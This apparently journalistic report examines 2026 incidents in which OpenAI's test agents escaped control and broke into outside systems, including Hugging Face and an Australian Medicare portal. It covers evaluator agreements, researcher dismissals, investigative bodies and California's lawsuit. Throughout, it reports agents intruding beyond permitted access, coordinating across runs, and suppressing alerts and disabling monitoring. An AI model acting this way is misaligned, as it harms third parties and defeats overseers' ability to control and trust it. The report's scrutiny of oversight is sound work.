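In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

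| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, perhaps, the company's monitoring | One training run; the second assessment has no agreed scope yet |
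| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's agreement is the most fully documented. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

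Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. This gives OpenAI some incentive not to block an embarrassing fact, though readers would learn only that something was missing. An employee's account of an ignored alert would be hard to publish under these rules, because there may be no document to confirm it.

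In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, whose research exposed the wiki case, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might be the best evidence for a review of incident response, since a search might quickly show whom the internal team had told in May. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

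The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their assessments therefore leave out the incident protocol OpenAI introduced in August. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its agreed assessment does not include this work.

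The terms are still better than those of a trial that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, using company devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The reviewers had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired them, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

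### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three employees. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all later confirmed this in an open letter. The blogger thezvi describes them as closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models.

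The researchers dispute OpenAI's reason for dismissing them. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he did so but gave no further details. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published".

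OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it or which rule each person broke. Nobody has shown that METR received anything it was not entitled to, or that the three researchers were dismissed over the contents of its report. OpenAI may have a good case that it prefers not to argue in public, since companies usually keep employment matters private, but the researchers may also be right.

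Whichever is true, the next employee to meet an outside reviewer will know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over handling information. Written permission like Anthropic's would protect both sides, because staff would know what they may share and the company would have a clear rule to cite if someone shared more. OpenAI's list of approved staff gives part of this protection, but OpenAI chooses who is on it.

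### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under a presidential order, to study major cyber incidents. The board brought together government officials and private-sector experts. It had no power to compel evidence, and its members had other full-time jobs.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known inquiry concerned a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs, and then told Microsoft. The board questioned about 20 organisations and experts, with Microsoft's cooperation. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion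 "was preventable and should never have occurred", and criticised Microsoft's security culture as well as its technical failures.

The board also examined Microsoft's response, including its public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. By November it had told the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft might have left the error in place for much longer if no outside body had been entitled to keep asking. METR and Redwood could not have pressed OpenAI for a correction in this way, because their terms did not include confirming OpenAI's account.

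In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was still investigating Chinese intrusions at US telecoms companies. No law specifically protected the board, so an incoming administration could end its work with a memo.

### How air-accident investigation works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a firmer legal basis. Congress made it independent of the transport department in the 1970s, and the board can subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines must report accidents to it immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

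When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates an airline accident, it invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to supply technical experts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but it bars lawyers and insurers from taking part. The NTSB decides what to publish and when. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a Boeing executive gave journalists unreleased details about a panel that had blown off a 737 in flight.

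US law forbids people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, though they can generally use the facts its investigators collect. Companies can therefore speak more freely to investigators without depriving victims of the facts. Legal privilege also encourages candour, but by keeping the analysis from everyone outside the company.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Records open to them | Access to staff | Who controls publication |
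|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | Data almost all from 7 to 13 July | Nine researchers | Reviewers, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| CrowdStrike, same intrusion | OpenAI, to assist its lawyers | Not public | Not public | OpenAI and its lawyers |
| METR, Anthropic's intrusions | Anthropic | Transcripts from inside and outside the incident period | Staff may share confidential information | Terms not fully public |
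| Apollo, OpenAI's November pilot | OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | Approved staff | Apollo, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft | US government | What the parties supplied voluntarily | Voluntary interviews | The government |
| NTSB, air accidents | The NTSB | Whatever is relevant, by subpoena if necessary | Interviews, by subpoena if necessary | The NTSB |

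### Whether AI needs a similar body

The evidence about the incidents of 2026 was divided among companies, which is a practical reason for having a public investigator. Four developers had break-ins through the same testing firm, and neither the firm nor any single developer has published a full account. The Hugging Face intrusion involved OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, Modal and one of Modal's customers. A public body could demand records from all the companies involved, which an investigator invited by one of them can't do. It could then establish who told the victims and when, which is still unknown for most of them.

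It could also choose which questions to investigate. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR and Redwood's examined in any depth why the warnings of June and early July went no further. An air-accident investigator would routinely interview the staff on duty about what they knew when they made each decision, and publish the answers without treating them as grounds for punishment.

Developers object mainly that outside investigations could expose trade secrets. CNA reports that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and a government body would have to protect a great deal of it. The NTSB handles manufacturers' confidential designs, but AI transcripts may reveal training methods that are easier to copy than an aircraft. A board could read the transcripts on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did, and publish mostly dates and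 decisions.

Critics can also object that outside investigations are slow. Major air-accident investigations often take a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model and much of its monitoring. Aviation investigators deal with the delay by publishing a preliminary report, normally within 30 days, that gives the facts without the causes. METR and Redwood published four weeks after their agreement, so a similar timetable for AI is feasible if the records exist.

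An air crash is also hard to hide, whereas a developer may be the only party that knows about an agent's intrusion. A board that copied aviation's investigators but not its duties to report accidents and preserve evidence would see only the cases that were already public. There may be too many cases to investigate each one fully, since OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by late September. The NTSB has the same problem with small aircraft, so it gives most of those accidents a brief inquiry and keeps its large teams for the few accidents that matter most.

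Making a board independent is harder. Few people understand these systems well enough to investigate them, and many of those work for a developer or hope to. Temporary staff from rival companies would learn about their competitors' weaknesses, a problem the Cyber Safety Review Board also faced with its private-sector members. Permanent staff would reduce this problem but would cost more. Legislation would protect a board better than a presidential order, though not completely, since the White House removed a member of the NTSB, which was created by legislation, in 2025.

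The private auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would be quicker to set up than an accident board and would not depend on Congress. They could also check, before the next intrusion, whether the August protocol works, which an accident board would not normally do. But as long as the developer chooses the auditors and can dismiss them, they can't be relied on to investigate a case that the developer wants to close.

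## Government inquiries and the California lawsuit

Governments can question a developer even when it would rather close the case. In 2026, a committee of Australia's parliament and several US state attorneys general (the states' chief law officers) questioned OpenAI about its agents and brought out dates and numbers that the company had not published. This material includes one side's allegations and OpenAI's own admissions, which carry more weight because they go against the company's interest. It includes almost no findings by a court or other authority that has weighed the evidence.

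### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It used an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the portal where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data.

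On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them:

| Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of old runs |
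| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |

Earlier accounts gave only the total delay, but these dates divide it into a detection lag of at most 54 days and a notification lag of at least 29 days for OpenAI. The usual total of 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, uses California time for the first date and Australian time for the second. With both dates in the same time zone, the total is 83 days.

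OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems. It wrote that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to get back in. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

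Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for a day and a half. Staff then treated it as a tip about a possible flaw and first checked whether the flaw existed. OpenAI was reporting an intrusion that had already happened, which is a reason to start saving logs at once, though checking first is sensible when a stranger reports a weakness. OpenAI isn't to blame for how slowly the news spread inside the Australian government, but it could have avoided much of that delay by copying in the national cyber security coordinator on 10 September.

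Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In the event the prime minister announced it first.

### OpenAI's explanation in parliament

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, and that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

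Kwon is a senior executive, so his admission establishes that OpenAI now considers the delay a mistake. His explanation justifies it poorly, because only Services Australia could examine its own server, and waiting put off the work that would have supplied some of the missing facts. On 26 August, as part of its reforms, OpenAI published a new response protocol that included a provision for coordinating notices to affected parties. By then its security team had had the Medicare case on record for at least two weeks, and the company took another two weeks to send the email.

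Kwon agreed with the committee that the Services Australia breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's message. This strongly supports searching old logs, even when the resulting notices are late. OpenAI told the inquiry that its search goes back only to November 2025, so it would not find anything older. The company had put the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day, which few smaller developers could afford.

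Kwon also promised immediate notice in future, with regular updates. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites.

The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. It was also considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law, but no authority appears to have reached a conclusion.

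### From a letter to a lawsuit

In the United States, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites press reports, including a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the Hugging Face intrusion for a week. According to the office's summary, the letter asks OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the intrusion until it can run them safely. The request to preserve records matters most for a later review, because a company that deletes evidence after such a letter may face penalties in court.

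Alabama went further on 24 August and announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report two days later. California then opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, announced its own subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

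California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He was also making his case to the public, in an announcement his office titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

### The two claims

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but does not claim to know them first-hand.

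The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's argument that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. This claim fits the facts less easily because most computer users have suffered no harm from these agents, so the state has to persuade the court that the risk itself is enough.

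Neither claim depends on a duty to warn victims. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and Bonta has relied on older, broader laws. Late or missing notices can still be evidence that OpenAI's oversight was poor.

The state wants a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money gained through them, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The court order would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could impose conditions on how OpenAI monitors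 its tests.

### The alleged warnings

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign is a different failure from missing one, because staff who never noticed a sign may have had no chance to act on it.

Infobae, citing NBC News, summarises the state's evidence. Most of it, from the alert of 27 June to the agents' return to the internet in July, repeats what OpenAI published in August. The state's newer allegation is that the pause OpenAI announced after an agent escaped during training on 20 September lasted only five days. The length of the pause doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem quickly or made only a token gesture.

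The deception claim may be the stronger of the two. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the state can produce an earlier public promise of constant oversight, it can contrast that promise with the admission. Much will depend on the promise's exact wording and date.

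Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers' lawyers will notice that the state used a voluntary report this way and may advise publishing less. But silence wouldn't have protected OpenAI either, since the state also accuses it of hiding the extent of the problem.

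### More than 80 incidents

California writes in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that only 27 of these cases were public, while other press accounts give 28.

The only public source for the number is the state, which is suing OpenAI. OpenAI's answer to the state is not public, and the state paraphrases it, so "lost control" may be the state's term for something OpenAI described more mildly. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Still, OpenAI's spokesperson does not dispute the number in the statements quoted by NPR, the Associated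 Press and CBS News.

Subtracting the 80 incidents from the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI says it has notified would be a mistake, because one incident may involve several organisations, or none if agents attack only OpenAI's own network. Some notices also went to organisations that suffered no harm.

The public does not know how many of the unpublished incidents reached an outside system, or whether and when OpenAI warned the owners. OpenAI may have told all of them privately, since it usually lets the affected organisation decide whether to go public. It could show this without naming anyone by publishing the dates when each incident happened, was detected and was reported to the owner. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents.

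### What OpenAI gave the state

The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected security incidents. Infobae describes the response as a 14-page letter that covered events already disclosed and did not include the documents the state had asked for. The letter may be one part of a longer exchange.

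The external communications could be the most useful part, because messages that describe security incidents to outsiders may well include notices to affected organisations, although the state does not call them that. If so, their dates would show how long each recipient waited to be told. "A few dozen" would also be far fewer than a complete set, given how many organisations OpenAI says it has told.

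CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) leads with the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and will keep doing so. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers, and they can have legitimate reasons to redact, such as protecting a victim whose system still has a flaw. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting victims or itself without seeing the subpoena and the company's response.

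### OpenAI's reply

According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying that since the Hugging Face incident the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

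OpenAI published more about its incident than most developers have about theirs, but neither report explains why staff let the test continue in June. The claim about notification is true of at least Hugging Face and the Australian agencies, although in the Medicare case notification took almost three months.

The complaint that OpenAI was singled out is partly fair, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real systems. None of those companies is known to have reported anything near 80 cases, but no authority is known to have forced them to give a number. OpenAI's case differs because its staff had seen agents escape before the worst attack. The fact that others did something similar is not usually a defence in court, though it is a good reason for regulators to ask the other developers the same questions.

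### Who first revealed the loss of control

The complaint and OpenAI's public account conflict on how the company learned of the attack. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In July, OpenAI announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. Its August report describes an internal alert on 19 July and a message to Hugging Face the next day.

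Part of the conflict comes from the phrase "loss of control". NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* recounts that Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI connected it with the attack on its own network only when the two companies compared notes on 20 July. The state's version is therefore close to OpenAI's August report if the state means the attack on Hugging Face. But if it means agents escaping onto the internet, OpenAI's own dates contradict the state's version, because an internal team had seen that in May.

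OpenAI may also have given the state a different account in its unpublished response. Its monitoring failed if it learned of the attack from the victim, and it failed to act if it already knew that agents were getting out. The messages the two companies exchanged from 17 to 20 July could resolve most of these questions, and both companies should still have them.

### Whether the June alert should have stopped the test

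California and OpenAI agree that staff investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue. The state calls the later attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" for the world, which implies that few people saw it coming. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's phrase alongside the state's accusations.

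The state's best argument is that the staff had learned more than the alert contained. Scanning could have looked like part of a hacking test, but the agents' message board and their use of an internal service to reach other machines could not. In OpenAI's favour, nobody is known to have had evidence on 27 June that agents were attacking another company, and the on-call staff had no clear rule for when to stop.

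It is also uncertain whether stopping would have prevented the attack. The two-day pause in early July didn't keep the agents off the internet, and a similar one in June might have failed too. A longer pause could have worked if the investigators had used it to ask why agents in separate runs were cooperating.

OpenAI's August protocol requires staff to pause unless they can show that an alert is false. This looks like a concession that they should have paused in June, but California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later precautions to prove earlier fault, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't discourage companies from making repairs. The state can still use OpenAI's statements about what happened in June and question the people who made the decision.

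### Federal and European inquiries

Other authorities have disclosed much less. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so late notification was probably not its original subject, though the inquiry could expand to cover it. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against the software company Blackbaud, which it accused of taking nearly two months to tell customers about a breach and of understating what the intruder had taken.

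Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. A senator can publish a company's answers, which regulators rarely do during an investigation, but no answers about when OpenAI warned victims appear to be public yet.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require documents and information from providers, and can fine those that give incorrect or misleading answers. It would first have to decide whether the Act covers a model that OpenAI never released. Its exchanges with OpenAI do not appear to be public either.

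### What a court could bring out

No court has ruled on any of California's allegations, and no later filing appears to be public as of early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer was not due before the middle of the month.

If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. It could then learn whom the internal team told in May, who approved the restart on 7 July, and when each affected organisation heard about the breach. The state would not normally get privileged material, which might include CrowdStrike's analysis.

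The documents released in Australia gave the date by which OpenAI's security team knew of the Medicare breach, which split the long delay into two parts. They show how officials in Canberra handled OpenAI's email, but not why the company took four weeks to write it. The answer is probably in OpenAI's internal messages, which a California judge could order it to hand over. But the judge could also keep them confidential, and the two sides could settle before anyone reads them in open court.
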